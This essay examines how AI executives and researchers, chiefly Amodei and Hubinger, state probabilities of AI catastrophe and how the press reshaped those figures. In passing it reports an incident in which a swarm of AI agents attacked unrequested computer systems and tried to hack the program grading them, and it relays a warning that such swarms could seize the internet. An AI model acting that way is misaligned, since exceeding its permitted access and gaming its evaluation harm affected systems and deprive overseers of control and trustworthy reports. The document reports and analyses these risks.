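# Do AI executives' risk statements borrow scientific authority? How companies use the language of probability

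## What a stated probability of catastrophe means

Several heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and many of their researchers, have publicly put a percentage on the chance that the technology ends in catastrophe. One of the best-known figures comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. At a conference in Washington in September 2025, an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", the field's shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said that he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well.

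A legislator who wanted to act on Amodei's 25% figure would need to know what "badly" covers. The interviewer asked about the destruction of humanity, but a dictatorship that rests on AI or an economic collapse would also fit the reply. The legislator would also need a date and the assumptions behind the figure, such as whether governments regulate the technology or whether companies succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Amodei's answer gave neither, and it didn't explain how he arrived at 25% rather than 15% or 40%. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed result, so he was probably speaking loosely to a live audience and had no calculation in front of him.

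### Frequencies, models and personal judgements

The percentages that reach the public are produced in very different ways. An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call the reference class, so its figure is a measured frequency. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses this example and points out that even here the estimate involves judgement, because nobody can prove which drivers are the right ones to count. They could be everyone in the same city, or only those of the same age with the same type of car. The estimate might change by a fifth or so depending on the choice, which is still accurate enough for an insurer.

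Scientists can use a model to estimate the probability of an asteroid impact that ends civilization, even though they have no count of such impacts. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency lets them extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. A sceptic can challenge the extrapolation and the dust calculation separately.

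A subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes something. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of someone who puts even odds on a meeting being a waste of time without consulting a table of past meetings. A listener can learn about the meeting from that number only to the extent that the speaker knows something about it. The theory behind such numbers requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent, so someone who gives an event a 25% chance of happening must give it a 75% chance of not happening, though 2% and 98% would be equally consistent. Every p(doom) is a subjective probability, and people have long disputed whether anyone can justify such a number for an event without precedent.

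A single percentage also doesn't show how much its author knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might extrapolate from those three sides and answer one in three. But the unseen sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true probability could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. The answer "one in three" doesn't show that range.

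Lohn applies the idea to a stated probability of 25%. He splits an expert's view into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I), with the three shares summing to one. The probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert with shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0 arrives at 25% and believes she knows everything relevant. An expert with shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 also arrives at 25%, but he has almost no evidence for or against catastrophe. Lohn's formula is one convention among several, and he concedes that his alternative measures are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. His practical advice, which does not depend on the formula, is that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

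### Where p(doom) came from

The term "p(doom)" seems to go back to May 2009, when a programmer, Tim Tyler, used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and, increasingly, in the dangers of AI. He used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that frightening people was good marketing.

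Among AI researchers and on forums like that one, the term became a quick way to compare opinions. It reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks of AI and attach numbers to their warnings. By December, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) had explained the term to general readers as a morbid question circulating in tech. A second, much larger wave of attention followed in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

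### Extinction, existential catastrophe and catastrophe

Journalists define "doom" differently. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines it as human extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some speakers mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. These outcomes are not equally likely, and a person can assign them quite different probabilities without contradiction.

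Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a world in which AI systems have disempowered people for good, or a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Since every extinction is an existential catastrophe, a person's figure for extinction cannot be higher than their figure for existential risk. Catastrophic risk concerns very large harm from which humanity may recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population affected and gives the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. Laws and company policies set their own thresholds, many of them far lower.

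Catastrophic and existential risk overlap, but neither contains the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, in a chapter on the mathematics of such estimates, that people could lose their say over the future through slow institutional change, without any catastrophe. The paper separates the probability of a catastrophe, p, from the probability, Q, that humanity avoids every existential outcome after one. The chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe is then p × (1 − Q). Suppose that Amodei's 25% referred to a catastrophe in this sense, and that humanity would have a 90% chance of avoiding every existential outcome afterward. The existential risk through catastrophe would be 2.5%.

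In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published estimates of roughly 20% for an AI takeover and close to 50% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Grey and Segerie list his p(doom) as 46% without noting what it refers to, alongside other people's estimates for other events.

The conditions attached to a probability cause as much confusion as the outcome it describes. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, counts about a dozen different probabilities that the term might mean. One is the chance that everyone dies shortly after superintelligence arrives, assuming it does arrive. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, gave 50% in October 2026 on exactly that assumption. Someone who thought superintelligence unlikely could accept his figure and still have a low overall p(doom).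 King also distinguishes a person's own impression from their estimate after taking other views into account. Hinton has given more than 50% as his own impression and 10% to 20% as his estimate all things considered.

A speaker can avoid most of this in a sentence or two. In the blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields medallist Gowers (2026) begins by defining the outcome as extinction by AI alone. This allows him to make a calculation that would be impossible for an outcome described as things going "really, really badly". If mathematicians could lower the probability by 0.1%, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives, a thousandth of everyone alive.

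### What it would mean to borrow authority

Shendruk complains that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Wright (2026) makes the same charge in the headline *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. More precisely, the charge is that audiences trust the figure as they would a measurement, although nobody has measured anything. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest this might happen because most probabilities people encounter come from some grounded method, so people have learned to take a risk more seriously when it has a number attached. Experiments can test whether listeners actually respond this way.

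A speaker can borrow scientific authority without intending to. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a "probabilistic dialect" among AI researchers, in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear the number as they would if Boeing's head of safety said it before takeoff. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates these probabilities is making a wild guess. Scribner printed that remark next to Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, but the Axios article on the "dialect", published the same day, gave only the range.

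Policy papers can also strip a number of its context. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, cites Amodei's earlier range of 10% to 25% shortly after the results of a survey of AI researchers. The paper uses the quotation to show that company leaders themselves see a danger. It is good evidence of that, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. A reader who goes from the survey's percentages to the interview's could easily miss the difference.

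### Five questions to ask of a figure

How much trust a given figure deserves depends on five questions. The most basic is whether the speaker states the outcome, the deadline and the conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires all three for any probability of catastrophe, along with the evidence and assumptions behind it. The deadline alone can change the implied annual risk tenfold. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, while a 10% risk over a century is about 0.1% a year. If the danger stayed constant, a 10% risk over a decade would grow to about 65% over a century. Hubinger stated an outcome and a deadline but no conditions. On stage in Washington, Amodei stated none of the three.

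Grey and Segerie report that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom), but some speakers explain part of their reasoning, which lets listeners see which assumptions they disagree with. When Bengio gave a figure of about 20% in 2023, his inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so something else must have lowered his total.

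Some speakers ask for trust because their past forecasts were accurate, but the record has to be relevant to the new forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is not evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Similarly, the head of an AI company may have predicted the progress of AI models very well, but success at predicting how fast the technology improves does not obviously carry over to predicting whether it will kill people.

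It also matters whether anyone could check or correct the figure. New data on small impacts can change the asteroid estimate, no matter who collects them. A 25% chance of things going badly is consistent with either outcome, and if the outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to check the estimate. In practice, only the person who holds a p(doom) can revise it.

Finally, the speaker may gain or lose something by stating the number. Some people still share the suspicion Tyler voiced in 2009. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post, written when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The incentives are hard to read, because a warning may persuade investors that a company's product is powerful but may equally lead to regulation that costs the company money. Narayanan and Kapoor add that, within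 the field, a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause.

A figure can fail all of these criteria and still be right. Someone who guesses that the half-seen die has stars on a third of its sides may turn it over and find that it does. Failing these criteria also doesn't mean the speaker is insincere. Amodei may sincerely believe his 25% figure, but a legislator would still need a further reason to plan for 25% rather than 5% or 50%.

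## What executives have said, and how the wording changed

Amodei had put a number on the danger at least two years before the interview in Washington. At a conference in Utah in July 2023, Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him about existential risks. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that in the short term Amodei worried about bias and misinformation, and within a couple of years about people using better models to do harm with science and biology. In the long term he worried about models that act on their own and become hard to stop, with existential risk at "the extreme end". Asked whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist, Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but he saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", and said it was "incumbent on us" to prevent that.

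Amodei volunteered this number; Kahn hadn't asked for one. It is unclear which outcome he meant, because "this" could refer to the loss of control he had just described or to AI as a whole, including what terrorists might do with it. His last remark makes the number even harder to interpret. If people can prevent the bad outcome, 10% or 20% could be the risk before they try or the risk that remains afterward, and those could be very different.

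Amodei's wording doesn't establish that the apparent increase to 25% in September 2025 was real. "Go wrong" had become "really, really badly", which sounds like a worse and therefore rarer outcome. Taken literally, the change means he had become more pessimistic than the two percentages alone suggest. But he was speaking loosely both times, and Axios noted that he had given 25% before.

In the same interview he discussed his prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, this time putting the probability in words. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody can be sure when an exponential moves so quickly, but that the losses were "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt a need to warn people. He had some early data on jobs. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* mentions research that found a 13% drop in entry-level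 office jobs, and Anthropic's own engineers had seen their work change. He gave a numerical probability only for catastrophe, although he had no comparable data on it. The interviewer's questions probably explain this, since people in the field don't usually ask for a probability of job loss.

### How the 25% lost its definition

Amodei's answer didn't specify the outcome, and journalists supplied their own descriptions. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". In its post on X, Axios described the same question as being about the chance that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the outcome a "society-ending disaster". Windows Central's headline linked the 25% to job losses and security risks, but the article later described it as the chance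 of AI "dooming us all".

Disaster, like existential risk, includes extinction and much else. If Amodei meant a 25% chance of disaster, he could put the chance of human extinction anywhere from zero to 25%. A journalist who replaces "disaster" with "destroys humanity" therefore turns an upper limit into an estimate. The headline about job losses makes the opposite mistake by broadening the outcome to include something Amodei was predicting separately.

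The range of 10% to 25% that people also attribute to Amodei has likewise been reported with different outcomes. In September 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher looked up p(doom) on Wikipedia. His blog post *P(doom)* (2026) gives the range as Amodei's apparent probability of "something bad happening", which would cover almost anything. Three months earlier Emily Chang of Bloomberg had interviewed Amodei. In the summary that accompanies the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he reaffirms a 10% to 25% chance of "civilizational collapse" and argues that Anthropic's actions lower that chance more than they raise it. The summary paraphrases him, so the phrase may not be his own. If it is, it is the clearest outcome attached to any of his figures, though it is not the same as extinction.

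Chang also asked Amodei whether his jobs prediction was still 50% or had gone higher, and his answer shows how loosely he can use a number. He complained that people always cut his statement down to three seconds. By his account, he had said that he didn't know what would happen, "but this is an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be." He was talking about jobs, but if he meant his p(doom) in the same way, 25% would stand for a range from about 8% to about 80%, half an order of magnitude on either side.

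A shorter, 47-minute version, *Inside Anthropic* (2026), leaves out his sentence about what the number meant but keeps his complaint about three-second clips. In the transcript, his reply to the same question begins with "I don't know exactly, but I'm still pretty concerned." The editors had to cut more than twenty minutes, and a qualification is usually the easiest thing to remove, so there is no need to suspect bad faith.

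### The essays of 2026

When Amodei writes about the danger himself, he mostly uses words rather than numbers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from January, opens with his advice to acknowledge uncertainty when discussing AI risk and to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about the subject. He calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. He complains that some of the least sensible voices rose to the top in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In the opening pages, he says it is "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for the technology, but that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail.

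By September his tone was more urgent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in the same week as Hubinger's post, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei describes the risks as "serious" and says that two things changed his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He writes that, left unchecked, it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident did little economic damage, but he writes that a more capable swarm with similar faults "could have caused catastrophic damage". Within 6 to 12 months, he worries, such a swarm "could be capable" of seizing control of the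 whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

This warning is much more useful to a legislator than "25%". Amodei describes the outcome, estimates the size of the damage and gives a date between March and September 2027. He makes the warning conditional on capability growing while the faults remain, and he cites an incident that other people can investigate, but he gives no probability. "Could be capable" is also hard to refute, since a swarm might have the ability and never use it. Even so, a sceptic can dispute this warning at several points, rather than only answering "25%" with another number.

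He is less specific about what slowing down would achieve. He believes that an extra year or two spent on making models safe could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong", but he does not give the starting level of risk for that reduction. Cuts from 25% to 5% and from 1% to 0.2% are both fivefold reductions, but a government might accept a large economic cost for the first and refuse it for the second.

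Amodei followed this on 30 November with a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which he recalls deciding, around 2016, whether to work in the field. He says that some people then imagined building AI was like rolling dice, with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", and that people still do. He thought this was fundamentally the wrong way to look at it, because the size of the risks depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He writes that nobody can reduce the risks to exactly zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small."

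"Very small" has no agreed meaning when the outcome might be everyone's death. Even the 0.1% in Gowers' calculation stood for millions of lives. Amodei also doesn't say who has to make the right choices. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, addressed this question the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He reads the essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough, though he grants that Amodei never says so. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too.

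Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts the point without arguing for it. Anthropic's strategy is to build the technology and pull other companies toward safer practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this strategy makes sense only if careful management can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. So Amodei has to believe that it can. This explains why he would hold the view but doesn't show that it is wrong, and Mowshowitz finds important truth in it. Developers can certainly make the risks worse through mistakes, and safeguards do deal with most of the problems of present systems.

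The critics did find exact figures in the November essay, but these are lengths of delay. Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic would start with 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland's group estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would postpone it by about two weeks. The group stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. Even so, outsiders can put Amodei's durations into a model and dispute the result, which they can't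 do with the phrase "very small".

### Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Pichai

The heads of rival companies have been no more exact. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, has put his p(doom) as high as 20%, according to Axios. In July 2025, after releasing Grok 4, he said that AI would "most likely" be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. "Most likely" fits a 20% chance of a bad outcome, but it also fits 2% or 40%.

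His response to the September essay was "Dario is right." *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he then repeated his view that human-level AI is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. This ranks the two risks but gives no probability for either, and there is no agreed probability of nuclear war from which a listener could work out the risk from AI.

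Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied within hours that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised independent evaluators the same access to his company that Amodei had offered at Anthropic. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) quotes both replies and points out that neither man had defended the position by 17 September, after President Trump had called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, also backed the essay, though "more cautiously", according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*.

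The leaders of the field agreed on a remedy, which doesn't show that they agreed on how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% and someone who thinks it is 50% can both want outside evaluators, so their agreement is hardly evidence for either figure.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, discussed p(doom) on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025. He gave no percentage in the lines that Axios quotes. He said he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", but thought that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high." These statements are compatible if the underlying risk is the danger people would face if they did nothing, and the optimism is about how they will respond. Amodei's 2023 remark similarly paired a risk with a duty to prevent it. Neither man said how much of the risk he expected people to remove.

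### Warnings that many people signed

In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence warning published by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Senior scientists such as Hinton and Bengio also signed it. The statement called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not put a number on that risk.

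The sentence is more definite about the outcome than any of Amodei's statements that include a percentage. It gives no probability, deadline or conditions, which is probably why so many people could sign it, even with very different estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton's figure of more than 50%, along with the 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years that he would give if he were advising governments. Someone whose estimate was 1% could also have signed, since a 1% chance of extinction is reason enough to make something a priority.

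The statement is therefore good evidence that its signatories took extinction seriously, but it is little help in judging how probable they thought it was. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quote it just before giving their own view that extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. They clearly label this as their belief, but a hurried reader could still think the signatories had endorsed it.

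In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a longer statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from which Amodei took his phrase two months later. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They see "a real risk" that AI progress accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and they say they can't be more exact because it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. They don't mention extinction, but they describe a mechanism for the risk and ask specifically for American support for an international effort to develop the means to slow down.

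The table sets out the main statements. "None" means that the speaker's reported words don't include the item.

| Statement | Outcome | Deadline | Conditions | How it came up | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | None | None | Volunteered, when the interviewer asked if he was an optimist | None for the number |
| Joint statement, May 2023: no probability | Extinction | None | None | Volunteered | None; compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
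| Pichai, 2025: "pretty high" | p(doom), undefined | None | None | Podcast interview | None |
| Musk, by 2025: up to 20% | p(doom), undefined | None | None | Not reported | None |
| Amodei, September 2025: 25% | "really, really badly" | None | None | The interviewer asked for his p(doom) | None |
| Amodei, June 2026: 10–25% | "civilizational collapse", in a summary | None | None | Interview | None for the number; says Anthropic lowers the risk |
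| Employees, July 2026: "a real risk" | AI progress outruns understanding and control | None | AI research becomes automated | Volunteered | Companies believe they may be close to automating research |
| Amodei, September 2026: "could" | AI agents take over the internet | 6 to 12 months | More capability, similar faults | Volunteered | The attacks by OpenAI's agents; faster progress |
| Amodei, November 2026: "very small" | Risks of AI in general | None | "The right choices" | Volunteered | Risk depends on how people build and govern AI |

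None of these statements gives both a percentage and a deadline, and only one warning gives a deadline at all. A speaker could easily give both, as Hinton did when he imagined advising governments.

### Did the warnings become vaguer, or was there never a single number?

A suspicious reader could conclude that Amodei backed away from numerical estimates. He gave percentages when few people outside the field were listening. Once the public was paying attention and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, he wrote that risks "could" happen and that good choices would make them "very small".

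The dates only partly fit this story. He reaffirmed his range to Bloomberg in June 2026, nine months after telling Axios that he hated the term p(doom), and by then his company was worth nearly a trillion dollars. The kind of occasion seems to matter more than the date. All his percentages in the table come from conversations with journalists, while the words come from essays, where he had time to choose them. The change is also hard to call a loss of precision, because the percentages were never precise. "Could", applied to a described event within 12 months, is arguably more informative than 25% with no particular event. The November wording, however, is vaguer than the September wording in almost every respect, since it has no particular event and no date.

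Amodei says the risk depends on what people do, so there is no fixed number to report. The idea was already present in his 2023 remark that people had a duty to prevent the bad outcome, so he didn't invent it as an excuse under pressure in 2026. Developers can plainly make their systems more or less dangerous, but that doesn't rule out an overall probability. The risk of a car accident depends on how people drive, and insurers still put a number on it because they can estimate how people will drive.

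The same calculation works for AI, at least in principle. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% if the world makes careful choices and 48% if it makes careless ones, and that the two are equally likely. The overall probability is then half of 2% plus half of 48%, or 25%. The three inputs are invented, but the example shows that a person can say "25%" in one interview and "very small with the right choices" in a later essay without changing their mind.

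Someone in Amodei's position still has a good reason to avoid the overall figure. An insurer estimates risks that other people create, but Amodei's 25% includes a guess about what his own company will do. He also publishes warnings to change what other people do, so if a warning succeeds, the number in it goes out of date. For a government deciding whether to require safety tests, the 2% and the 48% would be far more useful than the 25%, because the difference between them is how much good policy could reduce the risk.

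That argument supports giving two numbers, though, and the November passage gives only "very small" for the first and nothing for the second. Even so, his statements together imply, though he doesn't say it, that he puts the chance of people choosing wrongly at about 25% or higher. If the right choices bring the risk close to zero, nearly all of a 25% chance of disaster must come from the cases in which people choose wrongly, and those cases must be at least as likely as the disasters they lead to. On that reading, his p(doom) is largely a forecast of how Anthropic, its rivals and a few governments will behave, which he has far more evidence about than he has about the end of the world.

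## How the press reported "more than 10%" in September 2026

The probability of catastrophe that drew the most attention in 2026 came from a researcher rather than an executive, in a reply to a colleague's resignation. Late on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which developers train a new model on vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He said Anthropic staff understood the stakes but continued because they believed nobody else would be as careful.

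According to Coxon, AI developers "earnestly believe" that the technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He gave no percentage in the passages that journalists quoted.

Hubinger supplied one the same night. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes his posts at length. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models "low", as Anthropic had in its latest risk report. He worried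 about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was "happening faster than we thought".

Hubinger's worry about self-improvement explains why he thinks the danger is growing, but not why he puts the probability above 10% rather than above 3% or 30%.

Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, then posted a thread, which he said was in a personal capacity. He gave no number either. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He said the plan, to the extent there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Marks and Coxon are well placed to know what their colleagues believe, but it is much harder to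 know whether those beliefs are correct.

On the evening of 9 September, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 70 million views, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) soon reported over 115 million. Fortune (2026) described a media tour that made headlines at the main news organisations, and reported that the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Another Fortune article (2026) pointed out that more senior people had issued much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was how many people it reached.

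Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the resignation for The Wall Street Journal, told PBS that the post drew wide attention because Coxon was quitting the industry altogether and because AI systems had recently hacked several companies. Those hacks are evidence about how AI systems behave, but nobody had produced a new calculation of the odds of extinction.

### Whose estimate it was

Hubinger leads a research team and is not an executive, and he gave the figure as his own estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the number "a personal estimate, not a company forecast", but also calls him "a serving executive". NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* calls him a "company official". Briefly News' *Shut It Down* wrongly calls him a former employee, apparently confusing him with Coxon.

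Other writers attributed the posts to the company itself. The summary of Scribner's article refers to "Anthropic's warning". The computer scientist and author Cal Newport claimed in the title of his response that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people. Anthropic had not responded to the resignation as a company when The Next Web published its article.

Hubinger's wording made it easy to mistake his own estimate for a shared one. He used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone, "I" for the number, and "we" again for the risk report. In a seven-minute PBS segment, Ramkumar paraphrased him as saying that "we think" there is a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which attributed the estimate to a group of people at Anthropic. Shortly afterward the presenter, Geoff Bennett, attributed a "roughly 10 percent chance" to Coxon, who hadn't given an estimate.

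This affects how authoritative the number seems. If Anthropic had published a 10% estimate, readers could reasonably assume that several people had checked it and that the company was prepared to defend it, whereas Hubinger could post his own without anyone checking it.

Press reports also dropped some of the qualifications in Marks's thread. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted him without his note that he was writing in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, kept the note but ended a quotation at "human extinction", just before "or similarly bad outcomes". Her readers would think Marks had described a narrower danger than he did.

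### Eleven reports compared

A comparison of eleven reports, chosen by hand and mostly from American and British outlets, gives a rough idea of how well journalists preserved Hubinger's own caveats. This small sample can show which mistakes they made, but not how common those mistakes were in the overall coverage.

Nine of the eleven reports made clear that the figure was a personal view. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* both quoted "I personally think". The BBC, as reprinted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), wrote that "he believes" the chance is greater than 10%. The exceptions were PBS and Sky News. The Sky News report, which appeared on the website of the radio station Gaydio, opens with "There is a more than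 10% chance" and names the source only at the end of the sentence, as a journalist might report a finding.

All eleven reports gave the ten-year deadline. The first Axios report also opens by saying that the researchers had warned of destruction "this decade", which matches Coxon's post but not Hubinger's estimate.

Fewer reports, only five, mentioned the "low" risk from present models. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* included it, along with the computer scientist Wendy Hall's suspicion that some of the messaging was marketing. Two of the other six conveyed something similar in their own words. Axios wrote that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat, and Bennett explained that the fear concerned a much more capable future system. Readers of the remaining four could more easily have thought that Hubinger was talking about the chatbots they already used.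 Some journalists probably left out the low present risk because they worked only from Hubinger's first post. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission, because even a two-paragraph news flash in Chinese, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, included the personal wording, the deadline, the low present risk and the worry about self-improvement.

None of the eleven explained how Hubinger arrived at his figure or mentioned asking him, though Fox Business did contact him for further comment. The BBC noted that he hadn't said how AI would wipe out humanity, but that concerns the mechanism rather than the number. Nolan compared his figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. She called the 10% close to Hubinger's figure. This is weak support for his figure, because the survey respondents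 were also giving opinions and the question also covered disasters short of extinction.

| Report | Marks the figure as personal | Gives the ten-year deadline | Includes "low" present risk | Asks how he reached the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, first report | Yes | Yes, but opens with "this decade" | No, but says nobody sees an imminent threat | No, but calls the warnings impossible to appraise |
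| Axios, on the extinction debate | Yes | Yes | No | No, but says 10% can stand for enormous uncertainty |
| BBC, on Slashdot | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fox Business | Yes, in a quotation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaydio, from Sky News | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes | No | No, but says it is not a measurement |
| Nolan | Yes | Yes | No | No, but compares it with a survey |
| Outlook India | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
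| PBS News Hour | No | Yes | No, but explains that the fear is about future systems | No |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PinkNews | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the headlines changed

Some of the largest changes were in headlines and summaries, which many people read without opening the article. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left out "more than". Hubinger had given only a lower limit, so his own estimate could have been 11% or 60%. The headline presents that lower limit as his estimate. Maxwell's summary also adds "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger didn't state. His 10% presumably allows for the chance that people develop proper safeguards, so his figure for a world without them would be higher.

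CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) combines a probability with the word "could", and several other outlets used nearly the same headline. Literally, this means a more than 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, whether or not it ever does. The ambiguity began with Hubinger, whose "it" refers back to a sentence containing "could", though he almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone.

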